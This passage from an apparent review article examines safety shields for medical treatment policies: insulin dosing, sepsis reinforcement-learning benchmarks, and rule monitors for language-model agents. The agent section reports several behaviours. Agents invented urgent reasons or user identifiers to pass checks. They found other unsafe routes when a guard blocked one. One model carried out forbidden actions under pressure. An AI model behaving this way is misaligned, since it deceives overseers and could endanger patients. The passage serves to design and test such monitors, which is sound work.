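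The margin of 10 mg/dL also needs better support. Kwon and colleagues chose it as about twice the model's root-mean-square error of 4.42 mg/dL. That error is an average over the two hours, while the theorem concerns the error at the worst moment. They also do not estimate α. In a separate test on what they call unseen data, the mean absolute error was much larger, ranging from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, compared with 2.8 in the main test. They do not explain the difference. With errors that average 30, a margin of 10 would often be too small unless nearly all the errors were underestimates.

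The training data for the forecasts came from a policy trained with CPO. But the shield also needs accurate forecasts for doses that such a policy would rarely give, including dangerous ones.

### Where the shield departs from the theorem

The theorem concerns actions that the shield permits, but the shield never fully forbids anything. It adds a penalty of −5, −10 or −15 to the logarithm of a risky action's probability and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The shield is therefore weakest when the policy strongly favours a dangerous action. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous bolus a probability of 90% and a safe alternative 10%. A penalty of −5 multiplies the 90% by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, which leaves the dangerous bolus at 5.7% after rescaling. If the policy had given the dangerous bolus 99.9%, it would be left at 87%. A penalty of −10 would reduce these two figures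 to 0.04% and 4%.

The shield also forecasts outcomes only for the bolus sizes to which the policy assigns the highest probabilities. If it penalises all of these, the other sizes, which it has not checked, become more likely. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to the actions the shield checks.

The pause in forecasting between 60 and 80 mg/dL leaves another gap. Kwon and colleagues introduced it because small amounts of noise in this range made the shield recommend snacks repeatedly. The pause does little harm below 70, where the simulator rejects boluses. Between 70 and 80, however, a small bolus can go through even if a lot of insulin is still active. This is a bad range in which to stop forecasting, because in the toy model a patient at 70 mg/dL with any active insulin is already outside the safe region.

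The measured gains in time in range are still valid despite these gaps, but they come from a simulator, and the theorem can't guarantee them for a shield that works differently from the one in the proof.

### Calibrating the margin

Conformal calibration could replace the assumed margin with a measured one. Researchers would make one two-hour forecast for each of n patients whose data was not used to train the model, and record each forecast's largest overestimate. They would then sort the n errors from smallest to largest and set ε to the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

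If the next patient is exchangeable with the first n, every order of the n + 1 patients is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list, so the next forecast will be too high by at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the margin is wider for a poor model.

With 99 patients and α = 5%, ε is the 95th smallest error. A finite margin at the 95% level requires at least 19 patients. The nine test patients in each group of the Kwon study would support a level of at most 90%, with the largest of the nine errors as the margin. Thousands of readings from the same nine patients would not raise that limit, because the uncertainty is about how the next patient will differ from them.

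The method can also provide joint coverage if researchers record the largest overestimate across all candidate doses for each calibration patient. This is easy in a simulator, which can restart the same patient for every dose. With a real patient, researchers can observe the error only for the dose the patient received.

The guarantee fails when new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients. In the test on unseen data, the mean forecast error in type 1 diabetes was 13 mg/dL for adults and 30 mg/dL for children. A margin calibrated on adults could therefore fail for far more than 5% of children, and the adult data would not show this. Calibrating on a mixture of ages would restore the guarantee for the mixture as a whole, but the failures could still be concentrated among children. Calibrating each age group separately would help if each group had enough patients, but it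 would not account for unrecorded differences, such as unusual insulin sensitivity.

Kwon and colleagues note that the guarantees of earlier conformal shields often do not hold when the underlying dynamics change. Their shield does not use conformal calibration, and they list explicit estimates of the model's uncertainty as future work.

### A rule-based gate for an online policy

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, placed a rule-based gate in front of a policy that continues to learn during use. Their virtual patients have ten features, including glucose, blood pressure and age, each scaled from 0 to 1. The policy chooses among five treatments. The gate checks vital signs against fixed ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.7 for glucose, and checks for drugs the patient should not receive. If oxygen saturation is critically low, it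 forces a conservative treatment and requests an expert's input.

Qin and colleagues measured safety as the share of steps in which the recommended treatment passed the gate without a fallback or an expert override. All five learning algorithms scored 99.9% in the offline tests. They scored 100% in the online tests, although the simulator raised the age of new patients by about 22 years partway through.

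These figures do not show that the gate made patients safer, because every algorithm used it and the gate's own rules defined safety. A harmful treatment that broke none of the rules would count as safe. In the offline tests, one algorithm had the same safety rate as the others but less than half their average return, which includes penalties for abnormal vital signs.

The offline rate is also hard to reconcile with the stated ranges. Initial glucose is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 32% of patients start outside the permitted range. A course lasts at most 50 steps, so if an out-of-range reading counted as a violation, the first steps alone would keep the safety rate below about 99.4%. The gate must apply the ranges in some other way, which Qin and colleagues do not explain.

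The study lists the simulator's accuracy and the fixed thresholds among its limitations. As described, the gate also keeps no record of earlier doses, so it can't enforce a cumulative limit.

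## Tests on hospital records

Hospital records contain things that simulators often leave out, such as late doses, missing readings and illnesses nobody modelled. But each record shows only the treatment the patient received. Suppose a shield would have cut a patient's fluid from one litre to half a litre, but the patient received the full litre and died. The record can't show whether the patient would have survived with less, what their blood pressure would have been after the smaller dose, or how that reading would have changed later doses.

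Researchers can use hospital records to count directly how many doses a shield would have blocked, and to check that its counters cope with missing or duplicated entries. To find out whether blocking those doses would have helped, they need to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. They can use the outcomes of similar patients whose doctors happened to give that treatment, or they can fit a patient model to the records and test the policy in that model, which is still a simulation.

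### Learning and judging a sepsis policy

Komorowski and colleagues derived their sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, from a fitted model of this kind. They grouped similar patient conditions into about 750 states, counted how often each dose led from one state to another, and computed the policy with the best expected outcome. Later studies mostly replaced the groups with neural networks that take the measurements directly. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the AI Clinician had no hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions.

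Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from the records of patients treated under another policy. One common method, importance sampling, gives each recorded course the weight

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose and b is the clinicians' probability of choosing it. The estimate is the average of w times the outcome. A patient whose treatment the new policy would favour counts for more, and a patient who received a dose it would never give counts for nothing.

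For a shielded policy, π is the probability of giving a dose after the shield has acted, so it is zero for every blocked dose. When the shield replaces a dose, the estimate therefore depends entirely on patients who received the substitute. If doctors never gave the substitute in that situation, the records contain no evidence about it.

This problem is severe for long courses of treatment, because few patients receive the recommended doses at every step. Suppose a policy recommends exactly one dose combination at each of 18 steps, and clinicians choose it 80% of the time, independently at each step. Only 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of courses would match the policy throughout, which is about 350 of the 19,418 MIMIC-III patients. If clinicians chose it half the time, the expected number of matching patients would be 0.07.

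Another method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a model to predict the return from each state and dose under the new policy. Its estimates vary less, but they rely on extrapolation in states where doctors rarely gave the dose being evaluated. Both methods also assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's outcome.

### When the sickest patients get the most treatment

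Confounding occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 200 patients share the same recorded state, but half are severely ill in a way that doctors can see but the database doesn't record. Doctors give a vasopressor to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others. The drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in the severely ill and from 12% to 10% in the rest.

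The drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 12% to 10% among the rest. But 80% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of untreated patients, so overall mortality is 34% (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10) among the treated and 19.6% (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 12) among the untreated. A shield built from these records might block the drug because it appears to raise mortality.

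If the database included severity, weighting could correct the comparison. Each patient would count as 1 divided by the probability (the propensity score) of receiving the treatment they got. The 80 severely ill patients on the drug would each count as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients and the 20 others on it as 5 each, so each of these two groups would count as 100. A covariate-balance check tests whether weighting has made the treatment groups similar in characteristics such as severity.

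*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* applies such a check to the usual sepsis data. The earlier studies with continuous states had no propensity models, so this study trained its own. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the model for all 25 dose combinations scored 0.48 on test data, and a model for the five fluid levels alone scored 0.66.

By convention, groups count as acceptably balanced if the difference between them is below 0.25, and the differences in the sepsis data exceeded this limit. The usual check divides the difference by the spread among patients, but this study divides it by the standard error, which is much smaller, so exceeding the limit is weaker evidence of imbalance than it would usually be. Measured in standard errors, even perfectly balanced groups would differ by about 0.8 on average by chance. The study acknowledges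 that the usual limit may not apply.

The study also checked whether weighting improved balance. On test data, it did for only the first two of up to 18 steps, or the first four when the actions were fluid levels alone. After that, the weights varied so much that they made balance worse.

Two standard methods for handling extreme weights had mostly stopped correcting anything at later steps, although they appeared to improve balance throughout the course. Clipping sets a maximum weight. If each recorded dose had a probability of 0.3, a patient's weight after six steps would be 1/0.3⁶, or about 1,370. With a maximum of 1,000, every such patient would get the same weight, which is equivalent to no weighting. The Hájek estimator rescales the weights within each group of patients who had the same dose sequence. Late in treatment, a group may contain only one patient, whose weight then becomes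 1 whatever the propensity score.

The study concludes that either the sepsis analyses have a high risk of bias or the available checks don't work for such long courses of treatment. In both cases, nobody has shown that the estimates are reliable. Passing the checks would not have shown this either. In the vasopressor example, all the patients share the same recorded state, so the recorded variables balance perfectly even though the unrecorded severity does not.

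### A benchmark that hides rare dangers

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turns the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients into a ready-made MDP. The MDP has 716 states, including three that mark the end of treatment, and the usual 25 dose combinations, chosen at four-hour steps. The reward is 1 for surviving 90 days and 0 for death, so a policy's expected return is its survival rate.

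The records average 13.27 steps per patient and fewer than 13 observations for each of the 17,900 pairs of state and dose. Choudhary and colleagues accept a pair only if it occurs at least 20 times. For any other dose in that state, the benchmark uses the average effect of the accepted doses.

This rule makes the benchmark easy to use, but it is a serious problem for testing a shield. Suppose a state has two accepted doses, with survival rates of 90% and 70%. A massive dose that doctors almost never gave would have a survival rate of 80%. A shield that blocked the massive dose would show little or no benefit, and might appear to harm patients if it substituted the accepted dose with the 70% rate.

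The same rule explains why a policy that picks doses at random achieves 78% survival, the same as the estimated clinician policy. Choudhary and colleagues say the benchmark is for comparing algorithms and should not guide medical practice.

Because the model is small, a program can also calculate the exact range of survival rates that policies could achieve in it. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, found a range from 63.3% under the worst policy to 87.5% under the best. The averaging rule raises survival even under the worst policy, so 63.3% is not a lower bound for real patients.

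Gross also calculated that, whatever the policy does, at least 52.7% of courses reach a state with low average blood pressure (the lowest quarter of values). No shield could therefore enforce a rule against entering such a state.

In another experiment, Gross used a shield to train a policy. Whenever the policy chose a dose that did not maximise survival in the model, the shield substituted a random dose that did. The trained policy reached the model's maximum survival rate of 87.5%. But further analysis showed that it relied mainly on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, which was the most influential input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy had learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the condition of the patient's organs. This reliance could not be detected from the high survival rate in the benchmark, and it means that an error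 in the fluid record could lead the policy to choose a wrong dose in almost any state.

### A filter for guideline rules

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) used ICU-Sepsis to test a policy with a runtime filter. They derived four constraints from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines. The learning algorithm combines implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the value of doses absent from the data, with a penalty for breaking the constraints. The filter then replaces any proposed dose that breaks a guideline rule.

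With training alone, the violation rate was 22.88%, the lowest among the learning methods compared. Adding the filter reduced it to 0.41%. The abstract reports a 97.2% reduction, but the two rates give (22.88 − 0.41)/22.88 = 98.2%.

This is strong evidence that penalties during training cannot replace a runtime check, but much weaker evidence of patient safety, because the filter enforces the same rules that define a violation, as Qin and colleagues' gate does.

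The remaining 0.41% could come from conflicts between two rules, a rule about the patient's condition, or the filter's lack of a counter for a rule about earlier doses. The ICU-Sepsis state is a poor substitute for such a counter because it groups similar patients, who may have received different total doses.

The filter changed about 21% of decisions. If these changes were spread evenly and independently, 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or 91%, of ten-step courses would include at least one. The filtered policy is therefore a substantially different treatment, and its survival rate needs a separate measurement. The reported rate of 78.4% is for the policy before filtering, and it is close to what random doses achieve:

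| Treatment | 90-day survival |
|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 77% |
| Random doses in ICU-Sepsis | 78% |
| Estimated clinician policy in ICU-Sepsis | 78% |
| Policy of Zhang and Mi, before filtering | 78.4% |
| Best possible policy in ICU-Sepsis | 87.5% |

A survival rate after filtering would still be hard to interpret. If the filter blocked a rare, dangerous dose, the benchmark would compare the substitute treatment with an average of ordinary treatments.

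### Keeping a policy close to recorded care

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, restrict patient states and doses together to try to prevent a policy from relying on predictions about unfamiliar situations. Many offline algorithms discourage rare doses, but a series of common doses can still lead to a patient state that the records barely cover, where the fitted model is unreliable.

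It trains a classifier, called a guardian, to draw a tight boundary around the recorded pairs of state and dose. Each pair outside the boundary counts as one violation. A constrained learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return in the fitted patient model, while keeping the expected discounted total of violations below a limit. If that limit is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, the probability of leaving the boundary at least once in the first 18 steps in the model is at most 0.05/0.99¹⁷, or about 6%.

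Separate constraints discourage oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. These constraints also apply only to averages over patients.

The tests used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The policy chose continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor, and its reward was higher when a score of organ failure was lower. The table compares three versions with the clinicians:

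| Measure | Clinicians | Cost limits only | Guardian only | Guardian and cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | – | 0.004% | 57.1% | 54.9% |
| Estimated mortality | 6.32% | Not available | 2.32% | 1.38% |
| Index of vasopressor changes | 4.34 | 50.5 | 1.24 | 4.34 |

(The guardian-only version also used a different learning algorithm, so the last two columns differ in more than the cost limits.)

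The first result is convincing. Without the guardian, the policy almost never agreed with clinicians and changed vasopressor doses wildly, despite its explicit safety limits. Those limits depended on the model's predictions, which were unreliable for the treatments the policy had moved to.

The fall in estimated mortality is much less certain. The clinicians' figure of 6.32% should not be read as a 90-day death rate, because 23% of patients in the ICU-Sepsis records died within 90 days. The best policy also disagreed with clinicians on 45% of decisions. If agreement were independent at each of 18 steps, fewer than one of the 18,923 courses would be expected to match the policy throughout. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about a course of treatment that almost no patient in the records received in full.

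### Problems with the guarantee

Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within familiar states and doses for a chosen number of steps. The proof depends on a bound on the chance that the guardian's boundary includes unfamiliar state-dose pairs. This bound is exp(−2N²Δ) in the theorem but exp(−2NΔ²) in the appendix proof, where N is the number of recorded pairs and Δ is the difference between two error levels used in the proof.

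With Δ = 0.01, the first formula requires 13 recorded pairs for 95% confidence, and the second requires about 15,000. Thirteen pairs could not plausibly outline a region with 15 dimensions (13 patient measurements and two doses).

Another step in the proof is invalid: the learned region being no larger than an ideal one does not mean it lies inside it, since a smaller region can be partly or entirely outside a larger one. The experiments also used a simpler classifier than the one in the theorem. The guardian did help in the tests, but the theorem doesn't yet support that result.

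### Training constraints and runtime shields

Yan and colleagues distinguish their guardian from a shield because the guardian limits which policies the algorithm can learn and then plays no part in treatment. Their claim that real-time correction is infeasible in medicine is too strong, since insulin pumps already subtract active insulin from each correction dose, and a sepsis policy that decides every four hours leaves plenty of time for a check.

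Training constraints and shields protect against different failures. A training constraint can stop an algorithm from exploiting errors in its patient model, which a shield with a few dose limits might never detect. If a new patient is unlike those in the records, or someone enters a blood pressure incorrectly, the training constraint can't respond, but a shield can still enforce a maximum dose.

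A hospital could also keep the guardian running during treatment to warn staff about unfamiliar situations. The guardian would be less suitable for choosing a substitute dose, because the records contain little evidence about what works in those situations.

The guardian also checks each state and dose separately, so every step can look familiar even when the total dose is rare, unless the state includes a dose counter.

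### Clinicians' choices as a safety standard

Keeping a policy close to recorded care relies on the assumption that common treatments are safe. This assumption is often useful because doctors avoid many dangerous doses. But the restriction would allow a harmful practice shared by many doctors and block a better treatment that few had tried. The MIMIC-III records date from 2001 to 2012, so a policy restricted to the care they describe may exclude later improvements.

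Some researchers try to learn the safety rules from clinicians' choices. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) does this partly because a fixed cap on vasopressors ignores differences in what patients tolerate. The criticism is fair, but confounding affects learned rules too. If doctors gave high doses mainly to patients who were already dying, a program could attribute deaths to the dose when the illness caused them.

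The same study found that an earlier sepsis policy recommended excessive vasopressor doses and sudden changes between doses. Choudhary and colleagues warn that abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or disturb the heart rhythm. They add that a policy based only on the present state may make many such changes, citing *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020). A shield can prevent these changes by storing which of the five vasopressor levels was given last, which would expand the ICU-Sepsis model to at most 716 × 5 = 3,580 states.

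Clinicians would still have to decide how large a dose change is too large, and how quickly a shield should let the dose rise when blood pressure collapses. Records can show how often doctors made large changes and what happened next, but sudden changes are most likely when a patient is deteriorating, so the severity of the illness would confound the outcomes. Reliable evidence about the limit would have to come from studies that follow patients forward under a planned protocol. Such studies are still scarce. In a review of AI decision support that includes sepsis care, Raszke (2026) found that most studies relied on retrospective databases.

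## Tests of language-model agents that act on patient records

A language model can also serve as the treatment policy. It reads the patient's record and proposes orders through tools, which are functions for tasks such as retrieving a laboratory result or placing a medication order. The model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, another program runs the call, and the model reads the result before its next step. Researchers call such a system an agent.

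A monitor for an agent follows the sequence of tool calls, with their arguments and results, and can look up facts in the database. Many hospital rules require one step to come before another. An agent may have to check a patient's allergies before ordering a drug, retrieve a laboratory result before increasing a dose, or obtain approval before releasing an order. The monitor can enforce the order of these steps without a model of the patient's body. Checking the arguments is harder because they can be any text. A sepsis policy chooses among 25 dose combinations, but an agent can name any patient, drug and dose. The monitor must also make sure that an allergy check for one patient does not permit an order for another.

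### Agent-C's rule language

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a shield for rules of this kind. They tested it in retail and airline customer service, not in medicine, but its rule language could express many hospital rules. It has five predicates, shown here with medical examples:

| Predicate | Requirement | Possible medical rule |
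|---|---|---|
| Before | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it has already called another | Check allergies before ordering a drug |
| After | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it later calls another | Request a potassium test after giving potassium |
| Seq | The agent calls one tool and later another | Review the drug list, then write the discharge letter |
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition | No single dose exceeds the maximum |
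| Exists | At least one call to a tool meets a condition | Request a pharmacist's review |

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which adds "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) to "and", "or" and "not". The rule that an agent must retrieve a patient's kidney test before ordering a drug becomes

∀p ∀t [order(p, t) → ∃t′ < t : test(p, t′)],

where p is a patient and t and t′ are positions in the list of calls. These positions are not clock times, so a rule about the last 48 hours needs timestamps from the database. None of the predicates adds up doses either. For a daily cap, a programmer would have to write a database function that returns the total so far, which Agent-C could then compare with the limit.

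Before a call runs, Agent-C gives the rules, the calls so far and the proposed call to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The solver looks for a way to continue the session that satisfies every rule. If the agent tries to order the drug before retrieving the kidney test, no later call can satisfy the rule, so Agent-C rejects the order. An unfulfilled "After" rule doesn't block a call, because the agent can still comply later. If the agent tries to finish before complying, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

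### Replacing a rejected call

A language model writes text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. With open-weight models, whose parameters are public, Agent-C can use these probabilities to delete a rejected call and generate another, such as a request for the missing kidney test. Companies that host closed models don't reveal all the probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again and check the new call. After a set number of failures, Agent-C returns an error message and the patient doesn't get the treatment.

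Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C permits keeps the sequence compliant, whatever the model outputs. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the database while the agent works. Hospital records don't meet this condition, because a nurse may enter a dose between the solver's check and the agent's order. The ordering system would need to repeat the check as it saves the order.

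### Compliance and completed tasks

The tests used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of tasks. The table shows compliance without it, and the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Model and tasks | Compliance without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
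|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

(Weighted by the number of tasks, completion for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 66.1% to 69.3%, as the abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports. The abstract of the 2025 preprint gives 71.8% and 75.2%, which do not match the detailed results.)

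Perfect compliance is expected from the theorem, so task completion is more informative. The gains for Qwen3-32B show that rejecting a call can lead a weak model to make a better call. But even with Agent-C, both closed models failed more than half of the airline tasks, so following every rule about the order of calls does not ensure that an agent completes its task.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail scenarios in which the customer pressed for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden action in 29% of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

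Other guards had lower compliance than Agent-C. DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy, raised Qwen3-32B's retail compliance to 77% but cut completion to under 10%. AgentSpec, which uses hand-written rules, reached 84% compliance and 37% completion. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), so stricter enforcement can reduce the number of tasks completed.

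### Duties that depend on a tool's answer

An "After" rule in Agent-C can require the agent to request a potassium test after a potassium dose. It can't require that a result comes back, because Agent-C's rules can't refer to the results of future calls. The solver checks only that at least one continuation complies with the rules, and that continuation may depend on what a laboratory or nurse does. The rules are therefore satisfiable but not necessarily realizable, meaning that the agent may be unable to guarantee compliance through its own actions.

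*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) models the tools' answers as an opponent's moves, as in a safety game. Its shield adapts the method of *Follow the STARs* to language-model agents. The shield blocks calls that would make a breach unavoidable and suggests a call that would bring the agent closer to its goal. It also stops the agent from finishing while a duty remains unmet. The design addresses a common failure in which a blocked agent keeps repeating the same forbidden call. On three benchmarks covering eight domains, shielded agents followed procedures better than unshielded ones, and small open-weight models with the shield outperformed closed models without it.

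MENTOR uses language models to translate a written manual into formal rules. One model writes the rules, another writes sample sequences labelled as compliant or not, and both revise their work until the rules and labels agree. Anand and colleagues note that agreement is evidence, but not proof, of a correct translation. If both models misread "hold the drug" as "keep giving the drug", every check would pass, so a clinician would have to review the rules.

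Agents may also supply false facts to satisfy a rule. In the travel-booking example in *MENTOR*, agents often invented an urgent reason to justify a business-class ticket. A medical agent could falsely report severe pain to justify an extra dose, so the monitor should take such facts from a nurse's entry instead of the agent's arguments. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that invented user identifiers to pass authentication and, when a guard blocked one unsafe route, found others. A dose limit therefore has to cover every tool that can lead to a dose, including free-text messages to a nurse.

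### Auditing with a language model or with logic

Hospitals could instead ask a second language model to read the log and report breaches. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares this approach with TRAC, in which a language model labels the facts that are true at each step and a program applies a temporal-logic rule to the labels. After each step, the program rewrites the rule to state what remains to be done. For example, the rule "eventually retrieve the kidney test" stays unchanged until the agent retrieves the test, and then becomes "true".

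TRAC found breaches more accurately than language-model judges in a logistics problem, a cooking game and a set of simulated science tasks. TRAC with labels from small models outperformed the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that the judges had trouble reasoning about the order of events as well as recognising them.

Tests on artificial logs support this explanation. Smaller models began to make mistakes when two relevant events were about 10 steps apart. The strongest models tested could apply a simple rule across gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they too became less accurate with more complicated rules. A patient's record can easily contain hundreds of entries between a dose and the blood test that should follow it. A stored bit or timer doesn't become less accurate as that gap grows.

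TRAC's theorem guarantees correct verdicts only if the labels are perfect. A drug code in an order is easy to label, but a note that a patient "came out in hives after amoxicillin years ago" requires interpretation. If a model misses the allergy, the logic applies its rules correctly to a false label and reaches the wrong verdict.

### Predicting and preventing breaches

A version of TRAC is also meant to prevent breaches. It samples several possible continuations of the agent's behaviour, up to three steps ahead, and estimates the risk as the share that break a rule. If the risk is too high, it can choose the best of five new outputs, remind the agent of the rule, or switch to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced breaches without a significant loss in task performance.

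Sampling is weaker than an exact check. If a breach has a 10% chance of occurring, five independent samples will all miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The steps after the first are also sampled as if no new input will arrive, so the estimate can miss a breach that an unexpected laboratory result would cause. For a fixed rule about doses and tests, checking each call directly is more reliable.

How a guard responds to a breach also affects how well the agent performs. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on artificial tasks with up to 50 required calls. In one setting, the guard blocked a forbidden call and issued a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for two strong ones. Another setting ended the run after three breaches of the same rule, which gave the worst results for four models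 because they had no chance to recover.

The first guard isn't a strict shield, because the agent can overrule it by insisting. Such a guard may be suitable for enforcing a preference about paperwork, but not a maximum dose. Elkoussy and Perez also score compliance as a weighted share of the rules an agent follows. If an allergy check counted for one point out of 20, an agent that skipped it could still score 95%.

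### "From Guardrails to Compilers"

Zheng, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, propose a system designed for clinical agents. It would enforce six classes of constraint:

- indications and contraindications from guidelines
- correct medical codes for conditions, tests and drugs
- a traceable source for every claim
- limits that depend on the patient's history
- access and privacy policies
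- rules for uncertainty and clinicians' overrides

The proposed system has four layers. The specification layer holds the constraints, and the planner turns a request into a sequence of tool calls with checks between them. The execution layer runs the calls and stops when a check fails. The audit layer records the evidence, checks and overrides in a file for the clinician to sign. In the main example, an agent drafts treatment options for a patient with colorectal cancer and a KRAS mutation. The system detects that cetuximab is contraindicated for this mutation and issues a warning instead of recommending it.

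The system would block any breach of a hard rule, but clinicians could override a soft rule by signing a reason. This distinction is sensible, since Zheng and colleagues cite override rates of about 90% for drug-interaction alerts that ignore the patient's circumstances. But classifying a rule as hard can cause harm. The sepsis guidance they cite calls for a bundle of treatment within three hours, with blood cultures taken before antibiotics. If nobody could draw the blood in that time, a hard rule requiring cultures first would block the antibiotic past the deadline.

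Zheng and colleagues write in their abstract that safety, security and auditability would "hold by construction", but they report no implementation or experiment. They suggest testing formal guideline rules on past patients to measure how often the rules wrongly refuse or permit a treatment. They also propose building a small version with one class of constraint and measuring what it catches and how much overhead it adds in real hospital work. These are good plans, but the system's benefit to patients is unknown until someone carries them out.

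### Medication orders in simulated records

MedAgentBench, a simulated record system, tests clinical agents more directly. It contains 300 tasks written by physicians, 100 patient profiles and about 785,000 record entries. Only three of the tasks require a medication order, so *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) added 15 tasks on replacing potassium or magnesium. That paper tests whether language-model judges detect errors inserted into agents' work.

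The simulator is poorly suited to testing rules that span a course of treatment. An agent has at most eight rounds, each with one request to the server, so a sepsis course with 18 decisions would not fit. The server also acknowledges orders without saving them. If an agent orders potassium and then reads the record again, the order is missing, and a monitor that relied on the record would permit a second dose. A monitor that kept its own list of calls could prevent this, but the test couldn't show how the first dose changed the patient's potassium.

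Other clinical systems combine language models with fixed checks. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), a language model extracts facts from the record and a separate program applies the guideline to them. As with TRAC's labels, a wrong fact can still lead to a wrong decision. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) evaluates in 680 scenarios an agent with checks on its tool calls, but the agent schedules appointments and does not order drugs.

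### A correct procedure and an unsafe dose

Suppose an agent is treating an infection with an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the body. Zheng and colleagues give a rule for such drugs: no standard dose if the eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30. The agent makes these calls:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieve allergies | None recorded |
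| 2 | Retrieve latest eGFR | 62, from Monday |
| 3 | Order a standard dose | Order placed |
| 4 | Retrieve latest eGFR | 24, from Wednesday |
| 5 | Order another standard dose | Awaiting the shield's check |

A programmer might write the rule as "before a standard dose, the agent has retrieved an eGFR of at least 30". Agent-C would then permit step 5, because any earlier result of at least 30 satisfies the rule, and Monday's was 62. Zheng and colleagues point out that the rule has to refer to the latest result in the database. The corrected rule permits step 3 and blocks step 5.

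At step 3, the monitor can prove that the agent retrieved this patient's latest recorded eGFR before ordering the dose and that the value was at least 30, but not that the recorded value of 62 reflects the patient's current kidney function. The sample may have come from another patient, or the kidneys may have started to fail after Monday's test. If one result in 200 belonged to the wrong patient, about 50 of every 10,000 compliant orders would be based on another patient's result. Nor can the monitor check whether the antibiotic will work against this infection.

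Procedural safety means that the required steps took place in the required order, while physiological safety means that the patient's body stays within safe limits. A list of tool calls alone cannot establish physiological safety. In the earlier insulin-stacking example, the policy had a correct glucose reading before each dose and still gave three units too many.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on the records of 277 patients. The model flagged a problem for every patient who had one, but identified all the problems and the right responses for only 46.9% of patients. An agent that ran this review before each prescription would satisfy a rule requiring a review, even when the clinical judgement in the review was wrong.

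A tool-call monitor can enforce physiological limits if one of its database functions calculates them. For insulin, the function could use a patient model to return the largest dose that keeps the patient in the safe region, and the solver would reject any larger order. The guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the patient model and the dose record.

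## Safety limits in devices and trials with patients

In automated insulin delivery, also called an artificial pancreas, engineers hand-write limits on the dosing algorithm, and some of these limits are now in commercial products. Trials of learned dosing algorithms are fewer and mostly small. In the hospital trials, the main safety check was a doctor who could reject the dose.

### Stopping the pump when glucose is low

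Low-glucose suspension reduces or stops the pump's background (basal) insulin when glucose reaches or approaches a low value. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) reports that one such system was approved in Europe in 2009 and in the US in 2013. Predictive suspension forecasts glucose and stops the insulin before a low occurs. According to *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (2022), most commercial products use it to prevent lows overnight.

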